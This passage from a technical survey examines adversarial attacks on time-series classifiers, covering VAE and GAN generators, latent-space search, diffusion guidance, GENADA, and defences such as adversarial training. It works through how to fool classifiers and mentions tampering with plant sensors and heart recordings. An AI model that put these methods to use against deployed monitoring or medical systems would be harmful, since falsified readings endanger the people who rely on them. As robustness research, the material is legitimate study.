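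4. A linear layer expands the 32 values to 16,384, and three further layers each double the length, which gives 1,024 readings again.

A variational autoencoder needs only small changes to handle several channels. *TIMEVAE* (Desai, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes an encoder that takes a table of time steps by channels, and a decoder whose last layer outputs one value per channel at every step.

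The VAE draws each latent value with the formula

z = μ + σ · η

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and η a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, a draw of η = 1 gives z = 1.3, and η = −0.5 gives z = 0.1. This formula, known as the reparameterisation trick, makes training by gradients possible. All the randomness is in η, so for a given draw, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by exactly 0.01. Backpropagation can therefore pass through the sampling step to the encoder.

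### The training objective

A VAE's loss has two terms:

L = −E[log p(x | z)] + D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first is the reconstruction term, where p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original series x, and E is the average over random draws of z. If the decoder's output x̂ is the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance s² for every reading, this term equals the sum of (x − x̂)² over all readings, divided by 2s², plus a constant. It is therefore low when the reconstruction is close to the original.

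The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. The usual prior, which *Unconditional flow-based time series generation with equivariance-regularised latent spaces* (2026) also uses, is a standard Gaussian. For one latent variable, the divergence is then

D = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, the calculation is:

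- μ² = 0.25 and σ² = 0.64;
- ln 0.64 ≈ −0.446;
- D ≈ ½ (0.25 + 0.64 − 1 + 0.446) ≈ 0.17.

With 32 latent variables, the VAE adds up 32 such values.

The divergence is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the encoder produced these values for every series, z would be pure noise and would contain no information about the input. If the encoder instead kept μ = 0.5 and shrank σ to 0.01, z would be almost exact, but the divergence would rise to about 4.2. Training therefore makes the encoder precise only where this improves the reconstruction enough to offset the increase in divergence.

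This penalty also affects the layout of the latent space. Suppose the encoder gives two series latent means of 0.5 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. Their distributions overlap so much that the decoder often receives the same z for both, and it reduces its error by outputting something close to both series. Nearby points in the latent space therefore tend to decode to similar series. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) gives this smoothness as a reason to use VAEs for attacks.

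Desai and colleagues balanced the two terms by multiplying the reconstruction term by a weight between 0.5 and 3.5, which they suggest choosing by looking at the generated series or by tuning. Whether a program adds up the squared errors or averages them can matter much more than this weight. If each of 300 readings is off by 0.1, the squared errors add up to 3 but average 0.01, so averaging gives the reconstruction term 300 times less weight.

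After training, the decoder can produce new series from points drawn from the prior. These series are not adversarial samples, because neither term of the loss involves a classifier.

### Turning the VAE into an attack

When the generator is a VAE, the encoder turns the series and the surrogate's gradient into means and variances, and the decoder turns a point sampled from the distribution they define into the altered series. The output has the same shape as the input series, such as 100 steps by three channels.

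As in the univariate attack, Harford and colleagues train the surrogate by distillation.

The simplest loss for such a generator adds the divergence to the two terms of the plain version:

L = β · L_x(x̂, x) + L_y(f(x̂), r(f(x), t)) + κ · D

As before, the first term keeps the altered series close to the original, and the second moves the surrogate's probabilities towards the reranked target. The third is the VAE's divergence, weighted by κ. Harford and colleagues may arrange the terms differently, but any such attack has to balance closeness to the original, misclassification and the amount of information in the latent space.

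That balance is easy to upset. Suppose L_x is the mean squared difference, β is 0.01 and κ is 1. On normalised data, a generator that ignores its input and always outputs the average training series has a mean squared difference of at most about 1, which adds only 0.01 to the loss. Encoding even one latent variable with the mean and deviation in the example above would add 0.17. Training would therefore tend to stop the encoder from passing on information about the series, and the decoder could output nearly the same series for every input. If the classifier assigned that series to the target class, the attack would appear to succeed almost every time, even though the outputs would be unrelated to the originals. In this example, κ has to be far below 1 for the VAE to produce altered versions of particular series.

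The highlights that accompany the 2021 article state that the attack also works on unseen data without retraining. Once the surrogate and the generator are ready, attacking a new series takes these steps:

1. The surrogate computes the gradient for the series.
2. The encoder turns the series and the gradient into means and variances.
3. The attacker draws a latent point, or simply uses the means.
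4. The decoder outputs the altered series, which the attacker submits to the real classifier.

The trained generator only works for series with the same channels and the same number of steps as its training data.

Sampling also gives the attacker several attempts at each series. If each draw fools the classifier with probability 0.3 and the draws succeed independently, at least one of five draws succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. In practice the draws for one series resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. A fair comparison must still either limit the VAE to one attempt per series or give the plain generator random noise and the same number of attempts.

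The article's abstract also calls the new generator an "adversarial autoencoder". This term usually refers to a different model, in which a discriminator network, rather than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pushes the latent points towards the prior. In that model's name, "adversarial" refers to the contest between two networks during training, not to attacks on a classifier.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

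*Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020), an earlier preprint by the same researchers, uses the plain generator without a VAE, covers 18 datasets and does not test a defence. The 2021 article covers 30 multivariate datasets. Both studies attack nearest-neighbour DTW and a fully convolutional network, in white-box and black-box settings.

The preprint reports the number of adversarial samples for each dataset and their mean squared difference from the originals. Two combinations of attack and dataset produced no adversarial samples against nearest-neighbour DTW. The preprint's text, like that of the univariate study by Karim and colleagues, contradicts itself on how vulnerable the convolutional network is to black-box attacks. The detailed counts show fewer successes against the network than against DTW.

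According to the 2021 abstract and highlights, using the autoencoder increased the fraction of successful adversarial samples, and the new attack outperforms earlier generators for time-series classifiers. The preprint's results can serve as the baseline for this claim only on the datasets used in both studies, because the 12 additional datasets alone could raise or lower the average.

Comparisons across datasets can also depend on whether a study uses fractions or counts of successful attacks. The preprint uses Wilcoxon tests for these comparisons. The paired version takes the difference between two attacks on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Suppose the VAE has 30 more successes than another attack on a dataset with 3,000 test series and 12 fewer on a dataset with 40. With counts, the gain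 of 30 ranks higher. With fractions, the loss ranks higher because it is 30 percentage points and the gain is only 1. Fractions are the better choice here because the size of a test set is unrelated to the quality of an attack.

A higher success rate is an improvement only if the changes to the series did not grow as well. If the plain generator fools the classifier on 40% of the series with a mean squared difference of 0.05, and the VAE fools it on 60% with a difference of 0.15, either could be the better attack, because the plain generator might also reach 60% with changes that large. Training both generators at several values of β would make it possible to compare their success rates at equal distances.

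When there are many channels, the mean squared difference can also be small even though one channel has changed conspicuously. Suppose a plant has ten sensors and an attack moves only one of them, by one standard deviation at every step. The mean squared difference is then 0.1. Moving all ten sensors by 0.32 standard deviations gives about the same value, but an engineer looking at that one sensor would notice only the first attack. The largest difference in any single channel would distinguish the two attacks.

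The highlights also mention a simple defence procedure that makes a classifier less vulnerable while preserving its accuracy. An attacker can query the defended classifier and train a new surrogate and generator, so a test that reuses samples made for the old classifier would overstate the protection. This may have happened in the retraining experiment by Rathore and colleagues.

### What could explain a better success rate

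Replacing a plain generator with a VAE changes its size, forces all information through a few latent variables, and adds random sampling together with the divergence. Any of these could raise the success rate. Comparing only the plain generator with the full VAE cannot separate them, but two intermediate generators could:

| Generator | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|
| Plain generator | – |
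| Larger plain generator, with as many weights as the VAE | Size |
| Ordinary autoencoder with the VAE's layers | Narrow latent space |
| VAE | Random sampling and divergence |

If the larger plain generator did as well as the VAE, size alone could explain the VAE's performance. If the ordinary autoencoder did as well, the latent distribution would add nothing to the success rate. Sampling and divergence belong in one step because sampling has little effect alone. Without the divergence, the encoder could shrink σ towards zero and turn the VAE back into an ordinary autoencoder.

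A VAE can have a large number of weights. The network in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* has 1,672,449 parameters. The three linear layers next to its latent space account for 1,589,312 of them, or 95%, and each additional latent variable adds 49,154. Removing the layer that computes the variances would turn the network into an ordinary autoencoder with 524,320 fewer parameters. If an attacker decodes the means without sampling, that layer doesn't affect the output, although it did affect training.

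The latent distribution could plausibly contribute to the VAE's advantage too. Many UEA datasets contain few series, so a large generator could memorise changes that work on its training series but fail on others. Random sampling makes this harder because the decoder receives slightly different values each time it processes the same series. If this explains the VAE's advantage, the advantage should be large on unseen series and small or absent on the training series, whereas a generator that is simply more powerful should do better on both.

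The divergence is unlikely to help by separating the classes, since it uses no labels. Methods that need separated classes train for this explicitly. *GenFacts* (2025), which generates altered series to explain a classifier's decisions, trains a VAE with two extra terms, one for consistent classification and one that pulls latent points of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* trains a small classifier on the latent variables along with the VAE. In the attack on time series, class information has to come from L_y, which the plain generator also has.

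### Smoothing by the decoder

A VAE's decoder tends to smooth the series. Desai and colleagues say the narrow latent space removes noise, and acknowledge that the generated data may therefore deviate from the original. They consider this useful for forecasting because a model trained on the cleaned series can predict better. For an attack, smoothing has both advantages and drawbacks.

The amount of smoothing has an exact formula if the encoder and decoder are linear. Describe each series as a sum of uncorrelated patterns of unit length, and let λ be the variance of one pattern's coefficient across the training data. Minimising the VAE's loss gives a reconstruction that keeps, on average, a share of

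1 − s² / λ

of the pattern if λ is greater than s², and none of it otherwise. With s² = 0.1, a pattern with a variance of 1 keeps 90% of its strength and a pattern with a variance of 0.2 keeps half. A pattern with a variance of 0.05 disappears. Multiplying the reconstruction term by a weight divides s² by the same number. Going from the lowest to the highest weight that Desai and colleagues used could therefore reduce s² from 0.7 to 0.1, and a pattern with a variance of 0.5 would go from disappearing to keeping 80% of its strength. Real VAEs are not linear, so these figures only illustrate the tendency to drop whatever varies little.

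This tendency should help to suppress the sawtooth described in the earlier sections, because rapid alternation accounts for little of the variance in most recordings. However, the VAE with 1,024 readings could still produce a sawtooth if that fooled the surrogate, because its decoder's last layer computes odd and even time steps with different weights.

Smoothing also uses up part of the allowed change. Suppose a normalised temperature trace contains Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the decoder removes the noise but otherwise reproduces the trace perfectly, the mean squared difference is already 0.01 before the attack has done anything to change the label. This is the most that the usual budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm allows. About a third of the readings would exceed that budget individually, because their noise is more than one standard deviation from zero.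 The missing noise could also expose the attack, since a check that compares neighbouring readings would show that the trace is far too smooth for a real sensor.

The decoder may change the label without an attack. For example, a worn bearing may appear as a faint ripple in a vibration signal. Because the ripple varies little across the training data, a VAE may remove it, and the classifier would then label the machine as healthy. Researchers could measure this effect by passing each test series through a VAE trained only for reconstruction, with no misclassification term. If this changed the label of 20% of the series and the full attack changed 30%, most of the attack's success could come from smoothing alone.

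Desai and colleagues also tested how realistic a VAE's output is. They trained a classifier to tell generated series from real ones and reported its accuracy minus 0.5. The table converts these scores to percentage accuracy, where 50 means the classifier did no better than chance. TimeGAN is a generator trained against a discriminator.

| Data | Channels | TimeVAE | TimeGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sine waves | 5 | 52.1 | 93.7 |
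| Daily share data | 6 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| Air-quality sensors | 15 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| Energy use of appliances | 28 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The VAE's sine waves and share data were almost impossible to distinguish from real data, but its air-quality and energy series were easy to identify. A VAE therefore does not guarantee realistic series, which weakens the claim in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that changes made in the latent space stay within the range of real data. However, the experiment decoded series from random latent points, whereas an attack starts from a real series, so its output should usually be closer to real data.

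Two changes to the generator could reduce the smoothing. Some VAEs include an additional loss from a discriminator that judges the reconstructions. *Unconditional flow-based time series generation with equivariance-regularised latent spaces* describes this loss as helpful for generative models that work in a latent space. The decoder could also output only the perturbation, which the attacker adds to the original series. This would preserve the sensor noise, and any smoothing would affect only the perturbation. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) use an additive perturbation in *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, though their generator is not a VAE.

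### What the loss does not enforce

None of the loss terms above requires the channels to remain consistent with each other. In the reactor whose temperature and pressure always rise together, raising both by 0.3 at one time step adds 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 to the squared distance. Raising the temperature and lowering the pressure by the same amount also adds 0.18, so L_x penalises both changes equally, although only the first is physically possible. If the second fools the surrogate more easily, minimising L_y favours it.

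A VAE trained only to reconstruct real series can learn such relations. If one latent variable represents the reactor's load, changing it makes the decoder move temperature and pressure together. In the attack, however, the decoder also trains on the misclassification term, so it can learn to change the channels independently wherever that helps the attack. Training the VAE on real data first and then freezing the decoder would preserve the relations it has learned, but would give the attacker fewer options.

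Desai and colleagues build knowledge into a decoder in another way. The interpretable version of their model adds the outputs of separate blocks for trends and seasonal patterns. The trend block turns the latent variables into the coefficients of a polynomial in time, so it cannot produce a sawtooth. This still does not link temperature to pressure, because each channel has its own coefficients. The model can also combine these blocks with an ordinary decoder, but its output is then no longer limited to the shapes the blocks can produce.

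Sensor limits are easier to handle. A valve position must be between 0% and 100%, but a decoder with a linear last layer, as in the VAE with 1,024 readings, can output 104%. The attacker can clip the value to 100%, preferably during training as well, so that the generator does not rely on changes that clipping would remove. A limit on how fast the valve can move requires an additional term or a correction applied jointly to neighbouring readings.

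The generator also treats every window as a separate recording, so it can give the same reading different values in overlapping windows. Drawing new noise for each window makes this more likely, but using the encoder's means instead doesn't prevent it, because the encoder still receives different inputs. On normalised windows, the generator can also produce the kind of impossible input that the CERN study describes. A high success rate on the UEA datasets, where every recording is complete and separate, is therefore weak evidence that someone who tampers with a sensor could carry out the same attack.

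## Latent-space search and other learned generators

An attacker can also train a generative model such as a VAE on real data only, freeze it, and search its latent space for a point that decodes to a misclassified series. Proponents usually argue that the results stay realistic because the decoder has only learned to produce realistic series, unlike the decoder in the attack by Harford and colleagues.

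### Moving the latent code instead of the signal

FGSM and PGD add a perturbation to the signal itself. A latent-space attack encodes the series, moves the code by a small step ζ and decodes the result:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + ζ)

The budget limits ζ rather than the change to the readings. Because the decoder is differentiable, PGD can search for ζ the same way it searches for a perturbation of the signal.

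In the 100-second recordings that each contain one pulse, one latent variable sets the pulse's time and another sets its height. An attack on the signal can change each of the 100 readings independently, for example to add a sawtooth, while a latent-space attack can only delay the pulse or change its height. Delaying the pulse by a few seconds is a small step in latent space but a large change under a norm on the signal. The latent-space attacker also has only two numbers to adjust instead of 100, so far fewer small changes can add up.

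Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched latent spaces in this way for images and text. For images, they drew 5,000 random points at a time near the original code and widened the search range until a decoded image changed the prediction. This search requires only the classifier's labels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead uses a surrogate's gradients to move the latent code of a frozen, pretrained image VAE.

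Researchers have also applied the idea to sequences. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that predict the outcome of a business process, such as a loan application, from its steps so far. Changing these steps directly can produce an impossible order of events. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) alters the latent codes of children's 12-channel heart recordings to create extra training data.

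Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared the two kinds of attack on images. One of their datasets consisted of computer-generated letters, so they knew which images were possible. The possible image closest to an ordinary PGD sample was almost always the original, which means that PGD had moved directly away from the set of possible images. Latent-space samples were much harder to find, as expected when there are fewer directions to search. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020), which also used images, found no positive association between robustness to the two kinds of attack. A classifier that withstands PGD may therefore still fail against a latent-space attack.

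### The realism argument

The case for latent-space attacks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The decoder produces only plausible series.
2. A small latent step does not change the true label.
3. If the prediction changes, the classifier has therefore made an error on a plausible series.

If this is right, the errors matter even without an attacker, because a similar recording could occur naturally. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to such samples is essentially ordinary generalisation, since a large enough test set would reveal the same errors.

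Researchers often assume, without testing, that the decoder produces plausible sequences and that latent changes preserve their meaning. Yang and colleagues state both premises for heart recordings. Stevens and colleagues call the second the "label invariance assumption" and require every valid attack to satisfy it.

### Implausible output

A decoder's output is unpredictable at latent points far from the codes of all its training series. Suppose a machine ran at either low or high load in every training recording. A point halfway between a low-load code and a high-load code might decode to a realistic recording at medium load, or to a mixture that no machine could produce.

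Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, call such regions holes. They used PGD to find steps in latent space that changed the decoded image as much as possible. On three image datasets, the decoded images got worse as the permitted step size grew. Autoencoders without random sampling withstood the attack better than variational ones.

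Lu and Chen aimed to damage the image, whereas an attacker wants to fool a classifier. An attack may still end up in a hole, because the classifier probably had no training data near it either and is more likely to make mistakes there. A decoder could then produce plausible series at most random points but implausible ones at the points an attack selects.

Desai and colleagues tested plausibility by training a classifier to recognise a VAE's output. Soi, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift*, ran a similar test on ten multivariate datasets, including electricity and weather data. The generated series came from diffusion models, which create data by removing noise step by step. The researchers note that these models often produce better series than VAEs. An ordinary convolutional classifier trained on one generator's output reached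 an F1 score above 94 out of 100 on new series from the same generator. On three generators it had not seen, its average F1 score was 79.2, and it detected 57.2% of the generated series at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A detector designed for images did much worse, averaging 64.9 on the unseen generators. Labelling every series "generated" would have scored 66.7 if half the test series were real.

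A program may detect a series by tiny artefacts unrelated to physics, so a detectable series may still be physically possible. But the results are a reason to test the first premise for each decoder.

### Latent steps that change the true label

Suppose one latent variable represents the wear of a bearing, from 0 for a new bearing to 1 for a failed one. Wear above 0.5 counts as a severe fault and anything below as a mild one. An attack takes a recording with a wear of 0.55 and lowers this variable to 0.45. The decoder produces a realistic recording of a mildly worn bearing, and the classifier's label changes from "severe" to "mild". The change in the latent variable is small, but the new label is correct, so the classifier has made no error.

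This would count as a success if the attack were scored by changed labels. If the test recordings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, steps of up to 0.1 can move a fifth of them across the threshold, so even a perfect classifier would have a fooling rate of 20%.

Now suppose the classifier wrongly places the threshold at 0.6, and an attack moves a recording from 0.65 to 0.55. The label changes to "mild", which is a real error because the fault is still severe. A changed label alone does not show whether the classifier is wrong. In a simulation, the experimenter can set the wear and check the label against it, but for real recordings an expert would have to relabel the altered series.

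If someone tampers with the sensor on a severely worn bearing and the classifier reports mild wear, the diagnosis is wrong. But if the altered signal is exactly what a mildly worn bearing would produce, no classifier could recover the truth from it. That error should not count as a weakness of the classifier, and the remedy would be a second sensor or a protected data connection.

The heart recordings pose the same problem. Yang and colleagues' main label is whether the left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Patients at 39% and 41% have different labels but may have nearly identical recordings. In each round of training, the researchers alter only the 30% of recordings the model is least certain about, which may include many from patients near the threshold.

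The published settings make large changes unlikely. The search takes 20 steps of 0.001, so if it starts from the original code it can move a latent value by at most 0.02, well below the stated limit of 0.5. However, the formula that the attack maximises, as printed, subtracts the similarity to the original recording, so it rewards recordings that differ more. This may be a misprint. A few wrong labels may do little harm in training, and the researchers report competitive results with a tenth of the original training data. In a robustness test, though, wrong labels would inflate the number of successful attacks.

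Some of the label changes in Zhao and colleagues' images look similarly doubtful. To make a classifier label a church as a tower, their search sharpened the roof and narrowed the building, which may simply make it look more like a tower.

Stutz and colleagues address this by training a separate encoder and decoder for each class, and Stevens and colleagues do the same for business processes. A decoder trained only on severe faults should output only severe faults. Stutz and colleagues also restrict the latent code to the range that is common in training. This reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out, because a decoder that has learned how a recording changes as wear falls from 0.8 to 0.6 might continue the trend to 0.45. In loan applications, the classes also overlap from the start, because two cases can have the same early steps and different outcomes.

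Methods that explain a classifier's decisions use the same latent step for the opposite purpose. A counterfactual explanation shows how a series would have to change for the classifier to label it differently, and *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) describes several methods that find one in an autoencoder's latent space. The step from 0.55 to 0.45 would work well as a counterfactual explanation, even though it would be a poor adversarial sample.

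This literature also offers ways to check the label. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) describes decoder reconstruction as only an indirect way to enforce plausibility, and instead keeps the altered series close to real series of the new class, measured with a smooth version of DTW. For an adversarial sample, one could reverse this and require the nearest real series to belong to the original class. With enough recordings near the threshold, the series at 0.45 should fail this test. *GenFacts* includes a study in which people judged how interpretable its altered series were. In a comparable study of an attack, experts could label the altered series without knowing the originals.

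### The reconstruction control

Even if both premises hold, a latent-space attack can get credit for labels that change through the decoder's smoothing alone. The control is to measure accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions as well. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original series | 95% |
| Reconstructions without a latent step | 80% |
| Reconstructions after the attack's latent step | 40% |

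The reconstruction lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the latent step lowers it by another 40. Without the middle row, the attack would appear to cause the full 55-point drop.

The control also changes the success rate. Suppose there are 100 series, and the classifier labels any series it gets right in one row of the table correctly in the rows above it too. The attack then succeeds on 55 of 95 series (58%) when measured from the originals, and on 40 of 80 (50%) when measured from the reconstructions.

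Some definitions of success do not allow for this control. Zhao and colleagues search for the latent point that is closest to the input's code and decodes to something with a different label from the input's. If the input's reconstruction already has a different label, the closest point is the input's own code, and the attack succeeds with a step of zero. Comparing the decoded series' label with the reconstruction's instead of the original's would avoid this.

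An attacker could also add only the difference that the latent step makes:

x′ = x + Dec(Enc(x) + ζ) − Dec(Enc(x))

A step of zero returns the original series exactly. But x′ is no longer a direct output of the decoder, so even a perfect decoder would not guarantee that x′ is plausible.

### AdvGAN for several channels

Other recent attacks train a network to output the perturbation directly, so that once trained it needs no search for each new series. The AdvGAN attack by Wang and colleagues combines a generator of multivariate perturbations with a discriminator that scores how authentic the altered series look. They tested it on three UEA and UCR datasets against MLSTM-FCN, which combines an LSTM with a convolutional network, and report a higher success rate at a similar mean squared difference from the originals.

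If temperature and pressure rise together in every real recording, a discriminator that processes all channels together can learn to reject a series in which only one of them rises, unlike a plain distance penalty. However, it does not ensure that the altered series keeps its true label. If the generator turns a recording of a severe fault into a convincing mild fault, the discriminator will probably accept it, because it looks like a real recording of a mild fault.

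Wang and colleagues present their attack as an alternative to white-box methods, but an AdvGAN generator normally still needs gradients from the target or a surrogate during training. Once trained, it has the advantage of attacking new series without them.

### GENADA

The same distinction applies to GENADA, the generator that Baronov and colleagues tested on three UCR datasets. Its perturbation during training is

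δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so no reading can change by more than ε. The researchers train the generator G to make the frozen classifier predict the opposite of the true label. This training requires gradients through the classifier, even though the paper describes its setting as black-box.

After training, they replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading changes by the full budget ε. Suppose the generator has learned to leave a reading almost unchanged and outputs 0.01. With ε = 0.3, the change is 0.003 during training but 0.3 in the attack. The attack's perturbation can therefore differ considerably from the one that training optimised. It also jumps by 0.6 wherever the sign changes between neighbouring readings, which could be visible in a smooth signal.

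An iterative version applies the generator several times with smaller steps. The table gives the fooling rates for the residual convolutional network (ResCNN) and, for comparison, for PatchTST on Strawberry.

| Dataset and classifier | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
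| Strawberry, ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |

Across the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, GENADA has a mean fooling rate of 0.71 and its iterative version 0.74, compared with 0.80 for iterative FGSM. GENADA beat iterative FGSM in three of the nine, including the LSTM on PowerCons, where iterative FGSM probably got stuck. These averages somewhat overstate GENADA's performance, because the paper gives the best result among several generator architectures for each combination.

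In return, GENADA is fast once trained. It needs a single forward pass through the generator for each series, while iterative FGSM with ten steps needs ten backward passes through the classifier. But training on PowerCons for 200 epochs with 180 series takes 36,000 passes through the generator and the classifier, roughly the computation iterative FGSM would need to attack 3,600 series. Training a generator is therefore wasteful for attacking the 180 test series once, but it could save computation within hours in a plant that classifies thousands of windows an hour.

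Baronov and colleagues also distil the gradient attack into a generator. They run iterative FGSM once on every training series, store the perturbations, and train the generator to reproduce them by minimising mean squared error. Once the perturbations are stored, training needs no access to the classifier. The distilled generator keeps tanh during the attack because the stored perturbations include changes smaller than ε, which the sign function could not reproduce.

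The results depended heavily on the amount of training data. On Strawberry, with 613 training series, the best distilled generators nearly matched the original attack. On GunPoint, with only 50, the weaker generators did much worse. One generator architecture had a higher fooling rate than iterative FGSM, the attack it was trained to copy, on two of the Strawberry classifiers. A perfect copy could not have done this, but the generator's copy was imperfect, and some of its deviations may have happened to help.

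The paper also contains a theorem meant to limit how far a generator falls short of the best perturbation, but one step of the proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. For example, if the loss is five times the change to a single reading and the budget is 0.3, the best loss is 1.5, but a generator that outputs 0.2 reaches only 1.0. The shortfall is 0.5, yet the bound from that step would be zero because the loss is linear. The case for GENADA therefore depends on the experiments.

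Those experiments cover only univariate series with two classes, and the budgets were unusually large. Baronov and colleagues acknowledge that GENADA can leave visible artefacts and is sometimes easier to spot than the gradient attack. They report that it works when the generator and the classifier have different architectures, and argue that this supports black-box use. But if the generator was trained on that classifier's gradients, the result does not show that its samples would transfer to an unknown classifier.

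### Diffusion models

Diffusion models offer another way to combine realism with an attack. In training, the model receives a series x mixed with random noise η,

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · η

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. A network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new series, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

An attack can intervene after each of these steps. In its simplest form, it moves the partly denoised series x̄ towards the target class:

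xₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + s · ∇ log f(target | x̄ₜ₋₁)

Here f(target | x̄) is the classifier's probability for the target class, and s sets the guidance strength. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses this kind of adversarial guidance for images and also mixes in a reference image at every step. The remaining denoising steps can remove unrealistic traces of earlier changes, which ordinary PGD cannot do. *NatADiff* (2025) found that stronger guidance fooled image classifiers more often but seemed to make the generated images less diverse.

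*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys such attacks on text, image and combined vision-language models. Adapting them to a time-series classifier seems possible, since the formula works for any differentiable classifier. However, the sample is mostly noise in the early steps, so a classifier trained on clean sensor data may give gradients there that have little to do with the final series.

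Some attacks add a second guidance term to keep the true class. AdvDiff, which the survey describes, combines guidance towards a class with guidance that misleads the classifier. For a heart recording, the model would have to generate a signal that shows a given disease but that the classifier labels as healthy. *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (2026) lists diffusion models that generate heart recordings for specified conditions, but advises researchers to test whether the output shows the condition or merely looks plausible. If the model produced a healthy recording by mistake, the classifier would be right to label it healthy, but the attack would again be counted as a success.

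Researchers have also used diffusion models to generate false-data attacks, which falsify sensor readings. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) cites examples that target smart grids and estimates of a drone battery's health.

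## Defences and what they guarantee

Researchers may call a classifier robust because it withstood every attack they tried, because a proof shows that no change to the input within a stated budget alters the predicted label, or because it copes with ordinary sensor noise. A proof implies that every attack within its budget will fail, but otherwise none of these claims implies another.

### One classifier, three verdicts

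The linear classifier from the first section has 100 readings, with 50 weights of +0.1 and 50 of −0.1, and labels a window by the sign of its score. In this example, a normal window scores 0.8 and an attacker may change each reading by at most 0.1.

- **Ordinary noise.** Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per reading shifts the score by about 0.1. A wrong label would take a shift of eight times that, so noise will practically never cause one.
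- **An attack that fails.** Adding 0.1 to every reading leaves the score at 0.8, because the weights cancel. A researcher who tried only constant offsets would report that the classifier withstood every attack.
- **No proof.** Moving each reading against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 1.0, to −0.2, and the label flips.

If the score were 1.2, we could prove that no change within the budget would alter the label, because such a change can lower the score by at most 1.0. But the proof would cover only that budget. If a worn sensor produced noise with a standard deviation of 2 per reading, the label would still be wrong about 27% of the time.

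Accuracy under the attacks tried is an upper limit on a classifier's real robust accuracy. A proof provides a lower limit, usually certified accuracy. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) computes certified accuracy from the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a proven radius above a chosen threshold.

The two limits can differ widely. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the share of inputs that withstood an attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the first figure includes only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while the second counts every original error as a failure. The paper attributes the large gap to a cautious statistical bound. The attack may also have been too weak, since it used a surrogate instead of the defended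 model's own gradients.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, makes the worst loss within the budget small:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training series, the inner maximisation searches for the most harmful perturbation δ. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network to label the altered series correctly. Because the network changes after every step, the attack has to start again for each batch.

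Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes about 11 times as long as standard training, because each batch needs ten backward passes to find the perturbations and one more to update the network.

The inner maximum is also only an estimate. If PGD misses a harmful perturbation, the network never trains on it, and if the attacker uses a different kind of change, the budget may not include it. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, describe the defence as training on data that capture the noise the attacker plans to use, which a defender rarely knows. Their defences reduced forecasting errors by 72% on electricity data and 95% on hard-disk data, but both the attacks and the defences centred on FGSM and BIM, so these results give little evidence of how well the defences work against other attacks.

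Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found that the protection classifiers gain from adversarial training depends on which attack generated the training samples. Training on samples from the attack by Karim and colleagues did not make networks more robust to Belkhouja and Doppa's own attack, but training on samples from their own attack did protect against the one by Karim and colleagues.

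They also found that training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner samples lowered accuracy on unaltered series, and that FGSM lowered it most. They explain that a change within the norm budget can turn a series into one that really belongs to another class, so the network trains on wrong labels. On HAPT, a dataset of human movements, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed at least one reading by 1.5 or more in several series, while many pairs of series from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every reading. This makes wrong labels possible but does not prove them, because the attack may not have moved the series towards another class.

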